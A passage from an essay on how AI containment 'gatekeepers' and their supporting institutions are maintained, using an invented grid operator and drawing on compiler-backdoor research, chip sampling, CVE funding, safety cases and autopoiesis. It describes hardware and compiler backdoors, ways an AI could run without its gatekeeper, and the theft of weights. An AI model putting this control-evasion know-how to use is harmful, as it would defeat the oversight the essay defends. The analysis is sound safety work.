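If the two match, the regulator knows that somebody with a key on the maker's list signed the right fingerprint. To conclude that this server is running the verified program, the regulator also has to assume that the key exists only inside this chip, that the chip signs the fingerprint of the program it runs, and that the maker's list is correct. A chip with a hidden backdoor could pass because it left the factory with a genuine key. Ammann concedes that people need to be able to trust the hardware.

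The reply therefore shifts trust from whoever runs the server to the chip's maker and whoever controls the list of keys. This helps because a regulator can watch one factory more easily than 5,000 substations, and a chatbot's customer can get some evidence about the remote computer, which is more than Dickson allows. But one dishonest employee at the maker could now undermine every site at once.

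Tegmark and Omohundro describe the kind of attack such an employee might attempt. The attacker adds a tiny capacitor to a chip, and running a rarely used instruction enough times charges the capacitor and opens a backdoor. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to run that instruction often enough to reveal the backdoor. Tegmark and Omohundro propose to protect the manufacturing process and track chips after they leave the factory. They also want chips whose design guarantees that available sensors can detect physical changes above a certain size, but they list this as a research problem.

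### A compiler that hides its own corruption

The program that people read can also differ from the one that the server runs. Programmers write source code, and another program, the compiler, translates it into instructions for the processor. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that people can't tell from source code, even the compiler's own, whether the compiler translates programs faithfully.

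Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, begins with a harmless example. The compiler for the C language is itself written in C. Suppose a programmer wants it to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. The programmer writes 11 into the compiler's source once and compiles it. After that, the source can define the symbol in terms of itself, because the installed compiler already contains the number. Every later version will contain it too, although the number no longer appears in the source.

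A backdoor can spread in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that let him into any account. He also made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source code. He could then delete both alterations from the source. Anyone who read the clean source and compiled it with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson carried out the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

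In the grid company's case, a corrupted compiler could make the gatekeeper sign any command containing a certain secret number, even though the source code had passed every proof. A theorem about the compiled program, like the one for xv6, rules out this attack, but a corrupted compiler could also have altered the proof checker. The company can run several checkers from different origins and hope that no attacker has compromised them all. The checkers may still share a processor, and Thompson points out that the same trick would work in its microcode, the processor's built-in low-level program, where it would be almost impossible to find.

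### Compiling twice

A second compiler can expose Thompson's attack. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed the method from a short posting by Henry Spencer in 1998. Let A be the suspect compiler and s its published source, and suppose that its makers produced A by having it compile itself, as they often do. The tester takes an unrelated compiler T and computes

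$$B_1 = T(s), \qquad B_2 = B_1(s)$$

where T(s) means the program that T produces from s. The tester then checks whether B₂ is identical to A, bit for bit.

B₁ will look different from A because T compiles code differently than A does. But if s really is the source of A, B₁ and A behave the same way. Compiling s with A produces A, so compiling it with B₁ must also produce A. If A contains a backdoor that is missing from s, B₁ won't have it, and B₂, the file B₁ produces from s, will differ from A.

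The key assumption is that T doesn't contain the same backdoor. T can be slow, or even malicious in ways that don't affect the test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt T to match A exactly without knowing which compiler the tester will choose, and the tester could write one in secret. The compiler must also always produce the same output from the same input. Wheeler proved that the method works under these assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that contained a deliberate backdoor.

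A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to check the source for backdoors. The tester also needs to know exactly how the makers built A. Wheeler found it hard to recreate the version of GCC that came with the Fedora operating system, even with help from the company behind it, because distributors don't always record how they built their software.

Chips are much harder to compare than files because even two sound chips of the same design differ in small defects. The tester therefore needs a powerful microscope and a rule for which differences matter. The tester also needs the true layout, which can be hard to get because factories sometimes make changes that even the chip's designers are contractually barred from seeing. Even if one chip passes, the next one from the same factory may fail.

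### Examining 299 chips

Close examination of a chip can destroy it, so a buyer can examine only a sample. The arithmetic is the same as for broken seals. For a 95% chance of finding a recognisable fault that is present in 1% of a large delivery, the number of chips examined, n, must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

which means 299 chips. For a fault in one chip per thousand, it would take about 3,000.

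If all 299 pass, the company has good evidence that fewer than 1% of the chips are faulty. It has much weaker evidence about any particular chip. If an attacker had altered one chip in a delivery of 10,000, the sample would include it only about 3% of the time, and the company would have to examine 9,500 chips to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The company can do much better by choosing the gatekeeper's chip at random from the same delivery, after the sample has passed. An attacker who alters very few chips will then probably miss the gatekeeper, and one who alters many will probably be caught. If the attacker alters a fraction f, the chance of getting past the inspectors and into the gatekeeper is about

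$$f\,(1-f)^{299}$$

This is at most about 1 in 800, when f is 1/300. At $500 a chip, the company would destroy about $150,000 worth of chips for every delivery, which seems affordable for a region's power grid. For AI chips at $30,000 each, a single sample would cost about $9 million.

### Who holds which device

The 1 in 800 figure applies only if the chip in the gatekeeper came from the inspected delivery, and only a record of who has held the chip since then can show that. Ordinary repairs can make that record inaccurate. The DoD Inspector General describes "cannibalization", in which mechanics take a working part out of one aircraft to get another flying. If the grid company repairs a server this way and nobody writes it down, the record will describe the wrong chip. Signing keys help because a signed reply shows which entry in the record matches the chip that sent it.

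Smugglers deliberately make the record wrong by moving chips to someone other than the listed holder. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool could correct part of the record automatically, but only for Nvidia's newest chips.

Inspectors can also use sampling to check a register of chips. Suppose the register lists 100,000 chips, and 2,000 of them have gone to other owners without anyone updating it. If inspectors choose 299 entries at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 99.8%. But sampling the register can't find chips that were never entered in it. To find those, inspectors have to compare the register with the number of chips the factory made, or search buildings for unregistered chips.

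## The institutions that keep a boundary working

Somebody has to keep the register of chips, send the inspectors and pay them. A company can buy batteries and hire programmers, but only institutions can do some of a boundary's upkeep. These are regulators, legislatures, funders and other bodies that carry on when individual members leave. The invented grid relies on institutions for seven jobs.

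| Job | Who does it for the grid | If it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Set the acceptable risk | Legislators and the energy regulator | The gatekeeper goes on enforcing a limit that people no longer accept |
| Hold keys | The certificate issuer and the server's maker | Certificates expire and plants reject commands, or a stolen key stays valid because nobody withdraws it |
| Publish flaws | A public catalogue of software flaws | The company never hears of a flaw that attackers already use |
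| Inspect | The regulator's staff | Broken seals and altered meters go unnoticed |
| Require use | Legislators and courts | A rival wires its AI straight to the switches and saves the cost of a gatekeeper |
| Pay | Customers and taxpayers | The other six jobs stop, though seldom all at once |
| Act on alarms | Duty engineers | Somebody silences the alarm and switches the AI back on without finding the cause |

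Only the expired certificate stops the AI. In the other cases an AI keeps running with less protection than people think it has.

An institution can also fail without closing. Suppose each of the 5,000 plants and substations raises one false alarm a month, and an engineer needs half an hour to rule out a real fault. That makes about 167 alarms a day, or 83 hours of work, which takes ten or eleven people. If a budget cut leaves five, the company still has an alarm team, but about half the alarms go unread, and a real one has an even chance of being among them.

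Requiring use is the hardest of the seven jobs to arrange for every powerful AI, because one country can't do it alone. The British programme that set out to build gatekeepers ran into this problem.

### How Safeguarded AI changed course

ARIA backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing a power grid, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

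In November 2025, just before applications were due to close, the programme dropped a planned £18 million award to a non-profit organisation that would have developed the machine learning for the gatekeeper workflow. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He therefore thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the award was meant to develop, and that he would probably have chosen no winner. A colleague asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed that they should. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking mathematical models and proofs.

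ARIA then cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications such as grids and turned to cybersecurity. According to its programme page, the earlier plan was based on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong.

In 2026 Ammann took over as director from Dalrymple, who became the programme's technical adviser. Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began, and ARIA did not change the toolmakers' contracts, funding or objectives. The change of director seems to have done the tools little harm, because she already knew the work.

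In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. The programme ends in late 2027, and the questions Ammann lists as still open include how its tools will be maintained, documented and governed after that. A grid company that built its gatekeeper with these tools in 2028 would therefore depend on a maintainer nobody has named yet.

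In July 2026, Dalrymple said in *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he had based all his work from 2022 to 2025 on the premise that researchers would find a safe way to use AI, and that international coordination would then make everyone with enough computing power follow it or something equivalent. He no longer thinks such coordination is politically feasible. His main reason is a reported Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. He argues that even if the project fails, China's leaders have enough reason to expect success that they won't agree to slow down.

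Dalrymple still thinks the engineering could work. He believes people could build a container that would hold a superintelligent AI for at least 20 or 30 years. They could safely use its answers to problems that provably have only one best solution, since the AI would have no choice about what to answer. He estimates that such problems account for 5% to 12% of economic output.

This is one researcher's reading of world politics, and he allows that a serious accident could change it. He also thinks America and China could still agree to restrict their strongest models to vetted organisations. But the assumption that other people would agree to use the method failed, and neither he nor ARIA attributes the change of course to a failed proof or a broken chip.

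The loss matters less for a single grid, because a national legislature can require a gatekeeper on its own power network without China's consent, just as it sets its own rules for lifts. But no legislature can by itself stop somebody abroad from running an equally powerful AI without a gatekeeper.

ARIA is right to move quickly, because a research funder should drop a line of work when the facts change. But it would be alarming if a body that issues a boundary's certificates could end that service after one conversation.

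### A catalogue that nearly stopped growing

Companies learn of most software flaws through a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). It gives each flaw a number and a public record, and scanning programs compare the records with the software a company runs. The non-profit MITRE Corporation operates CVE, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA pays for it.

In April 2025 MITRE disclosed that its contract would run out on the 16th, with no renewal in place. Existing records would have stayed online, but nobody would have added new ones, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). For the grid company, that would have been worse than losing the website, because its scanner would have kept reporting no known flaws as more and more new flaws went unrecorded.

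CISA extended the contract at the last moment by using an option in it. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* puts the whole contract at $57.8 million, with extensions possible until March 2026.

Shortly before that date, CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract so that it was no longer about to expire. Brumfield reports in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CVE appears to have moved from optional spending to a protected line in CISA's budget.

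Some members of Congress want to put the programme into law as well. Tod Beardsley, who sits on CVE's board, explains their amendment to the annual defence bill in a post on the site of runZero, a security company. The amendment would keep CVE's money available until spent, instead of letting it lapse at the end of a financial year, and would give CISA formal control. On 30 June 2026 the House of Representatives voted down the rules for debating the bill, so members never reached the amendment. The House passed a version of the bill later that summer, but the Senate's draft did not mention CVE.

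A law can make an institution too rigid, as CISA officials warned in August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Laws can also lapse. An American statute that protects companies when they share information about attacks briefly expired in 2025, and Congress then extended it only until 30 September 2026 (The Record, *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*).

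Steady funding hasn't solved CVE's other problems. The programme had published more than 67,000 records for 2026 by mid-September, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 for the year, or about 260 a day. AI-assisted research is finding flaws faster. No engineer can read 260 records a day, so the grid company depends on its scanner, which can use a record only if it names the affected product in a form that a computer can match. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on such identifiers, says that a large and growing share of new records lack such an identifier. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, Starks (2026) quotes him as saying that this is the programme's most important problem and that CISA's new plan will not affect it.

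Budget cuts at CISA have led some specialists to ask whether another body should take over. In October, its head of vulnerability response announced that she was leaving after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

Still, CVE has lasted more than 25 years on American public money, and the 2025 funding scare ended in about a day. This is decent evidence that people will rescue an institution once they notice how much depends on it. It is weaker evidence that they will rescue smaller ones. The security industry protested when CVE was in danger, but few people outside one region would notice if the grid company's certificate issuer lost its funding.

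### The hundred-year rule for nuclear waste

People who bury nuclear waste must plan for much longer than governments usually last. One American standard requires designers to show a reasonable expectation that an undisturbed site will keep groundwater within radiation limits for 10,000 years. Guards, repair crews and monitoring staff could help, and regulators call their work active institutional control.

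The American rule 40 CFR 191 directs the responsible agency to maintain this control for as long as practicable. But assessors may not count on it beyond 100 years after disposal when they calculate whether the waste will stay isolated. According to guidance to the rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the federal government is nonetheless committed to owning the sites. A separate rule from the NRC, America's nuclear regulator, sets the same limit for sites the NRC licenses under another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, and requires the owner to manage a fund to pay for surveillance.

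The regulators therefore ask for upkeep but don't rely on it. A rough calculation shows why. If an institution has a 1 in 200 chance of collapsing in any year and nobody ever rebuilds it, its chance of lasting 100 years is about 61%, but its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 2 in 10²². A safety calculation that relied on the institution for that long would be worthless.

After the first century, rock and sealed containers have to isolate the waste. These are passive barriers, and a gatekeeper cannot become one.

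The assessment method carries over better than the engineering. Suppose the energy regulator lets the grid company count on outside support for only 30 days. The company must then show that if everyone else stopped work today, the AI would endanger nobody on day 31. With a guarantee that expires every week, the AI would have been off for at least three weeks by then. The grid would be in trouble without fuel and operators, but so would a grid that had never used AI. The test therefore separates the danger the AI adds from the danger of running any grid.

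It would also reveal growing reliance on the AI, because the company would have to report any rationing on day 31 that a region without AI would have avoided.

### Licences that assume somebody is watching

Regulators of nuclear reactors and airliners assume that oversight will continue for as long as the machine operates, since neither can be sealed behind rock while in use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a nuclear plant for up to 40 years, may renew the licence for up to 20 more at a time, and stations its own inspectors at plants. British nuclear operators must review the safety of the whole plant about every ten years. An airliner's certificate of airworthiness stays valid only while the operator maintains the aircraft as required. If engineers discover a dangerous fault in one type of aircraft, the regulator can order every owner of that type to correct it before flying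 again.

These regulators can assume permanent oversight partly because a working machine earns money. An airline pays for inspections out of ticket sales, and if it goes bankrupt its aircraft stay on the ground. Buried waste earns nothing, so guarding it depends on a fund or on the goodwill of taxpayers who got no electricity from it.

A working gatekeeper is more like the airliner, because the grid company can pay for its upkeep with the money the AI saves. The weights of a retired AI are the closest thing the company has to buried waste, because they bring in no money but a thief could still run them. The company can stop guarding them once it deletes every copy, but nuclear engineers have no such option with waste.

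### Safety cases and who revises them

Regulators in several industries require a safety case, a document arguing that a system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start writing a safety case early in development and keep revising it until the system goes out of service.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have published sketches of them. Feakins and colleagues object that most of this work concentrates on the decision to deploy. In one influential framework, Clymer and colleagues base their argument on a fixed "deployment window". Several proposals include monitoring after release, but Feakins and colleagues find that these proposals cover the rest of a system's life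 only briefly.

They also object to the resulting argument that a model is safe because its developer looked for problems and found none. Engineers test aircraft engines for bird strikes, but the case that an engine is safe rests mainly on decisions they made while designing it. An argument from tests alone is also harder to keep up to date, because when the model or its use changes, nobody can tell which of the old results still apply.

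Specialists have long called a safety case that nobody opens after approval "shelf-ware". Feakins and colleagues criticise a paper on AI for treating this as normal. According to that paper, British defence standards let testing stop once a developer has made one compelling case, but the armed forces keep re-evaluating their equipment until they decommission it.

This is good evidence about published proposals but weaker evidence about practice, since a company may revise its internal documents more often than researchers write about it. The deployment window is also defensible if it has a closing date, because the developer must then make the case again to continue, just as the grid company must renew an expiring guarantee. A safety case with no end date and nobody in charge of it is more worrying.

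Suppose the grid company's safety case names a person responsible for each of its twelve assumptions. If 15% of the staff change jobs each year and nobody updates the document, about five of the twelve names will be wrong after three years. Naming posts instead of people helps only while the company keeps those posts filled.

### Who could enforce upkeep in late 2026

The European Commission has the clearest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can use these powers after a model's release, so it could in principle re-examine the model in the third year. But the powers apply to the company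 that provides the model. A grid company that buys the model and runs its own gatekeeper would answer mainly to its energy regulator, whose inspectors may know very little about proof checkers.

American arrangements are less formal. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

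An examination before release can't catch a tamper battery that goes flat three years later. It also covers only the AI, while most of the grid's assumptions are about the equipment around it. Neither the European nor the American arrangement requires anyone to put an AI behind a gatekeeper.

The June order shows that a government can interrupt a service as well as protect it. A grid whose AI ran on one of the withdrawn models would have spent 19 days on its backup controller, even if none of its own equipment had failed.

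### Several maintainers instead of one

The CVE scare prompted people to build alternatives within days. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reports that a board member announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to carry on MITRE's work, and that Luxembourg's computer-incident centre launched a decentralised system for numbering flaws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a global catalogue that several countries would fund.

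Suppose three bodies help to run such a catalogue, and each has an independent 5% chance of losing its funding in a given year. If any one of them can run it alone, the chance that the catalogue stops that year is 1 in 8,000. If it needs all three, the chance is about 14%, compared with 5% if it relied on a single body. Adding bodies therefore makes a service more reliable only if those that keep their funding can do the whole job.

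Independence is also hard to achieve. The European Union has its own vulnerability database, but it uses CVE numbers, so a halt in new numbers would affect it too. Separate numbering would remove that dependence, but one flaw could then have several numbers. Beardsley fears this outcome if formal American control drives other countries to start their own schemes. A shared standard would help by letting separate bodies issue numbers in one format and record which entries describe the same flaw.

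CISA opposes handing the CVE vulnerability catalogue to private owners because it says they would put shareholders ahead of national security. The objection has some merit against a single private owner, but much less against a group of governments and non-profits, none of which could close the catalogue alone.

Open tools let users share upkeep in a similar way. ARIA makes the programme's proof tools open-source or permissively licensed by default, so anyone may repair them after 2027. The licence doesn't guarantee that anyone will, but it lets users share a maintainer. Suppose two engineers can maintain the grid company's proof checker for £300,000 a year. A company paying alone might cut that from its budget in a bad year. Thirty companies sharing the cost would pay £10,000 each, and if five withdrew, the rest would pay £12,000 each.

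Most countries can't maintain a backup energy regulator, but regulators can also share some of the work. Ammann points out that a proof's value depends on how many parties are willing to act on it, and wants proofs that one organisation can accept from another. If regulators in several countries adopted the same proof format, each could rerun the others' checks at little cost. A regulator that lost half its budget could still run the checker overnight, though it would have fewer people to inspect the meters.

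## What living systems show about boundaries that maintain themselves

Everyone who looks after the grid company's gatekeeper, from the regulator to the maintainer of its proof tools, stands outside it. A living cell does much of this work itself, making the membrane that surrounds it and repairing the membrane when it tears. Cells therefore look like a counterexample to the third premise of the upkeep argument, that whatever restores a boundary comes from outside it.

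### Machines that produce themselves

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that all living things share one kind of organisation, which they named autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. Their *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) defines an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produces components. These components must continually regenerate the network through their interactions and make it a distinct object by fixing where in space it operates.

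Maturana and Varela chose the word "machine" deliberately, because they thought that relations between parts explain a cell, as they explain a clock, and that no special living substance is involved. In their terms, a thing's organisation is the set of relations that make it the kind of thing it is, and its structure is its actual parts and their arrangement. A cell replaces its molecules all the time, so its structure keeps changing, but it dies if it loses its organisation.

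An allopoietic machine produces something other than itself. Maturana and Varela's example is a car, whose parts come from processes unrelated to how the car runs. The ribosome, which assembles a cell's proteins, is a less obvious case. It contains proteins that other ribosomes made, but Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, still class it as allopoietic because processes other than its own operation put it together.

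The gatekeeper is allopoietic, since it produces signatures rather than itself. Maturana and Varela add that an observer decides where an allopoietic machine ends, whereas an autopoietic one, such as a bacterium, sets its own limits by operating. The grid company's engineers can therefore choose whether to count the batteries, or the technician who changes them, as part of the boundary.

### A membrane on a grid of squares

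Varela, Maturana and Uribe also wrote a computer simulation of the simplest autopoietic system they could devise. It takes place on a rectangular grid of squares. At the start, one or a few squares hold a catalyst and all the others hold substrate, the raw material. The program then repeats these steps:

1. **Movement.** Substrate drifts into empty squares. Catalysts and loose links, which are heavier, push it aside as they wander.
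2. **Production.** A catalyst with two adjacent particles of substrate beside it can turn them into one link, which leaves an empty square. Each catalyst makes at most one link per step.
3. **Decay.** Every link has the same small chance of breaking down into substrate, whether or not it belongs to a chain.
4. **Bonding.** Links that meet can join into unbranched chains. Links in a chain stop moving.

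Sometimes a chain closes into a ring around a catalyst. Substrate can pass through the ring, and the catalyst keeps turning it into new links, but neither the catalyst nor the loose links can get out. When a link in the ring decays, a loose one eventually drifts into the gap and bonds there. This repair keeps the ring closed, so it continues to hold in the links needed for later repairs.

This works only for small rings. Varela and colleagues report that a link's chance of decay must be below about 1 in 100 per step, and that a ring needs roughly ten links to have any space inside. At 1 in 100, a ring of ten links has a 37% chance of lasting ten steps without a break (0.99 to the power of 100), and a ring of twenty has a 13% chance. Repairs depend on loose links happening to drift to the right place, so they can't keep up with the breaks in a ring that is too large.

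If someone stopped the program while a ring was closed, the screen would show an intact membrane. *Autopoiesis* calls such a frozen arrangement a crystal because nothing in it is producing anything.

When McMullin and Varela (1997) programmed the model again, they found that its self-repair depended on a rule the 1974 paper had left out, which they call chain-based bond inhibition. The rule stops loose links near a chain from bonding with one another. Without it, the links inside a ring form chains of their own, which can't move, and too few loose links remain to fill gaps in the ring. *Computational Autopoiesis* (McMullin, 1997) describes how the rule was found in unpublished FORTRAN code for the original model. For 23 years, anyone who rebuilt the model from the paper alone would have lacked this rule. The model has only three kinds of particle, and its inventors still left out a condition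 for its upkeep, so the grid company should not be too confident that its list of twelve assumptions is complete.

There is also some doubt about whether the model shows autopoiesis at all, because nothing in it makes the catalyst. The last step of the six-step test in *Autopoiesis* allows for parts that the system doesn't produce, provided that they are permanent and help to produce the others. But von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, concludes that the original rings are not autopoietic. He considers his extended version autopoietic, since it adds autocatalysis and membranes that grow and divide, but he thinks autopoiesis alone is not enough for a high degree of autonomy.

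The gatekeeper fails the fifth step of the same test, which requires the system's own components to produce the parts of its boundary, because the server's steel case came from a factory.

### Open to matter, closed in organisation

Both versions of the simulation need substrate from outside the ring, and real cells need far more. A human body holds perhaps 100 grams of ATP, the molecule that powers most of the work in its cells, and uses roughly 50 kilograms a day by continually remaking it. If the remaking stopped, the stock would last about three minutes, compared with eight hours for the gatekeeper's batteries.

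A cell is open to energy and matter but closed in a different sense, which biologists call organisational closure. The processes inside the cell make the membrane, and the membrane keeps their ingredients together, so neither could last long without the other.

Maturana and Varela say little in their theory of autopoiesis about what a living system needs from outside. They deliberately leave energy out of the definition, arguing that if the components can exist, their energy needs must already have been met. Like the company's guarantee, the definition holds only if those needs are met. Leaving energy out is reasonable in a definition of life, but it is not evidence that a self-producing system needs no supplies.

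UC San Diego reports that researchers in chemist Neal Devaraj's laboratory built a chemical cycle from nonliving ingredients. A chemical fuel activates fatty acids, which combine with other molecules to form phospholipids, the main material of cell membranes. The phospholipids then assemble into membranes on their own. These membranes depend on a continued supply of fuel, because when it runs out, the phospholipids break down into the original ingredients.

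### Constraints that maintain one another

In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) object that autopoiesis never explains how a system can be both open and closed, or how a cell differs from any other cycle in nature. They address this by distinguishing processes, which use things up, from constraints, which steer processes without being used up.

Something constrains a process over a given period if it changes the process but the process doesn't change its relevant features. Blood vessels constrain the flow of oxygen by directing it to every cell, and one circuit of the blood doesn't alter their shape. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Over longer periods, vessels and enzymes decay, and something has to repair or replace them. Constraint C₁ depends on constraint C₂ if C₂ acts on the process that makes or repairs C₁. Enzymes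 depend on ribosomes in this way.

A set of constraints has closure when three conditions hold:

- each constraint depends directly on at least one other in the set;
- each helps to maintain at least one other in the set;
- the set doesn't split into two separate closed sets.

The water cycle does not meet these conditions, even though it keeps repeating. Rain feeds rivers and rivers fill the sea, but none of them builds or repairs a structure that controls the others. The sun and the shape of the land control the cycle, and the cycle does not maintain them.

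The gatekeeper's signing program is a constraint because it changes which commands take effect, while signing a command doesn't change the program. The chips it runs on wear out over the years, and the gatekeeper doesn't help make new ones. The gatekeeper does help maintain the grid that supplies its electricity, but that loop isn't closure, because electricity runs the server without rebuilding it.

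The chip factory, the technicians and the hospital that treats them may all use electricity from the grid, so the region as a whole comes closer to maintaining itself than the gatekeeper does. Montévil and Mossio discuss a similar case, a group in which some people hunt and others cook. They suppose that the cooks depend on the hunters only indirectly, since other steps come between the hunt and anybody's survival, so they don't count the group as a single closed system in the strict sense. That seems right for the region too, because a technician, unlike an enzyme, can quit and go on living.

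Some critics object that closure also fits simple systems that nobody would call alive. This matters less here than in biology, and Montévil and Mossio don't offer closure as a definition of an organism. They state that closure does not mean independence. In their worked example of five constraints, three form the closed set, and one of the other two supports it from outside.

### Precariousness

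Enaction, an approach to the mind that grew out of autopoiesis, adds the idea that living systems are precarious, meaning that their processes would run down if the rest of the system stopped sustaining them. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) divides precariousness into three kinds. Roughly, the whole can fall apart (systemic), its processes stop without one another (processual), and everything runs down without a flow of energy (thermodynamic).

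One test case is the glider, a pattern in the Game of Life, a simulation in which squares on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is a group of five "on" squares that changes shape as it moves diagonally across the grid. If any one of the five is switched off, the glider never re-forms. *Enactivism and the Origins of Life* (2016) also finds traces of precariousness, which it describes as the possibility of death, in hurricanes.

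The gatekeeper's steel case is hardly precarious. It stays intact without power and would outlast the company's bankruptcy by decades. A cell needs constant internal repair partly because its material wouldn't last without it. Where a passive barrier is enough, copying the cell would make the design worse.

### A membrane and a gatekeeper compared

Cells quickly mend holes in their membranes. Calcium is about ten thousand times more concentrated outside a typical animal cell than inside. When the membrane tears, calcium rushes in and causes small sacs of spare membrane to fuse with the surface and patch the hole. In an experiment described in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, researchers punctured cells with glass tubes two to three thousandths of a millimetre wide. The holes closed in 10 to 30 seconds, and little of the dye inside the cells leaked out.

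| | Cell membrane | Grid gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what makes the parts | Mostly the cell's own enzymes and ribosomes | Chip factories, case makers and programmers |
| What detects damage | Calcium that leaks in through the hole | The runtime monitor, technicians' tests and inspectors |
| Who or what repairs it | Sacs of spare membrane inside the cell | Technicians and programmers |
| What comes from outside | Food, water and salts | Power, finished chips, keys, model updates and new rules |
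| What happens when repair stops | The contents leak out, and the chemistry that the membrane enclosed stops too | Signing stops if the server fails, but an outdated model goes on approving commands, and the AI keeps running either way |

Living systems also depend on outside inputs, so autopoiesis does not show that a self-sufficient boundary is possible. Cells even need calcium from their surroundings to detect a hole in their membrane. But cells do show that a system can find and repair its own damage, although the energy and materials must come from outside. The third premise of the upkeep argument is therefore too strong as stated.

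An alga in a pond can get its supplies without anyone's cooperation, as can a solar panel on the server's roof. The alga can live on light, water, carbon dioxide and a few minerals because it makes its own complicated parts. The gatekeeper imports its complicated parts ready-made from the few companies that can make them. The company therefore depends on other people more because it imports finished parts than because it imports anything at all.

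The last row of the table shows the difference that matters most for safety. A cell's chemistry can't continue for long without its membrane, because the ingredients drift apart. But the grid's AI runs on its own servers and can keep computing without the gatekeeper. If somebody wires it directly to the switches, it will work as well as before, or better.

Engineers can design an AI and its boundary so that they tend to fail together, as a cell and its membrane do, without copying the cell's self-repair. Suppose the AI's weights are stored in encrypted form, and the gatekeeper supplies a fresh key every hour, which the AI's servers delete when the hour is up. If the gatekeeper stops supplying keys, the AI stops within the hour. However, a thief who has already copied the unencrypted weights could still run them elsewhere, and a fault in the gatekeeper would now stop the AI from even analysing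 the grid.

### Boundaries as statistics

People's protected limits are another kind of membrane, and they belong in the safety specification. Lakin gives three examples in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. A bacterium survives only if its membrane does, a nation keeps its sovereignty only if nobody invades it, and a mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. Lakin suggests that much of what "safety" means for people could be preserving such limits. One advantage is that an AI wouldn't need to know what anybody wants, since it could respect a bacterium, for example, just by leaving its membrane intact. Critch also treats these limits as more fundamental than preferences.

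The proposed mathematics is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, leaves nothing more to learn about an inside from its outside. Suppose that, in a simple model, the weather affects the temperature inside the server's steel case only by warming or cooling the steel. Anyone who knows the steel's temperature then learns nothing more about the temperature inside from a weather report, so the steel's temperature is a Markov blanket between the inside and the weather.

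Critch's version is directed and runs through time. It divides the blanket into a passive part P, through which the world affects a person, such as the eyes and ears, and an active part A, through which the person affects the world, such as the hands and voice. V is everything inside and E is the environment. The measure of intrusion at time t is

$$\text{infiltration} = I\big(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1};\; E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

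Infiltration is the amount of information, in bits, that an observer who already knows the person's present inside and blanket would gain from the environment about the person's next state and actions. It is zero if the world influences the person only through the senses. Suppose a person is about to answer yes or no, and both answers are equally likely given the inside and the blanket. If a stranger with a remote-controlled implant fixes the answer, infiltration is 1 bit. A matching measure, exfiltration, measures information flow in the opposite direction, which is something like mind-reading.

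None of these quantities depends on what keeps the blanket in place. A steel case that technicians repaint every spring, an imaginary case that heals its own rust, and a neglected case that has not yet rusted through would all have the same statistics as long as they stayed whole. Similarly, a year of records showing no infiltration describes only that year. The records don't show what maintains the boundary, just as the frozen picture of the ring shows the membrane but not the production of links.

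Time is another difficulty for this mathematics. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple says the present version uses a single global clock that advances in steps, which he considers clearly inadequate. He would prefer to record only which events can affect which others. Closure of constraints can't be stated on one time scale, because it involves things that hold steady for seconds but need rebuilding over days.

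### Critics of Markov blankets and their answers

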